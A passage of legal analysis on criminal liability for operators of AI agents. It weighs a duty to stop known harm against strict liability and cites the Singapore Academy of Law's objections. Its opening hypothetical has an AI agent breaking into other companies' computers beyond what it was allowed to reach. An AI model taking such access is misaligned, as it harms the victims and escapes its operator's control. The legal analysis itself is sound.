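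Suppose the wholesaler tells the operator about the break-in, but the operator leaves the agent running with the same access. If the agent then enters another company's computers, a prosecutor may still be unable to prove the intentional access that American hacking law requires. A duty to stop known harm would cover the operator's failure to act without requiring the court to decide what the agent intended. It would also be fairer than strict criminal liability if the prosecutor had to prove that someone at the operator had received the warning.

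The Singapore Academy of Law objects that the 2018 proposals did not define what steps would be reasonable. The Academy would limit such offences to specific high-risk uses with clearer duties. For agents with access to other people's computers, the statute could require an operator to suspend the agent, preserve its records and tell the victim.

If it carried a prison sentence, such an offence could also deter people who cannot pay a large fine. Someone with $20,000 who runs a downloaded agent cannot pay a $3 million penalty, but may still fear prison. The threat of prison works only if investigators can find the person. The developer of the downloaded model, who no longer controls the copy, would not be guilty of failing to stop the agent.
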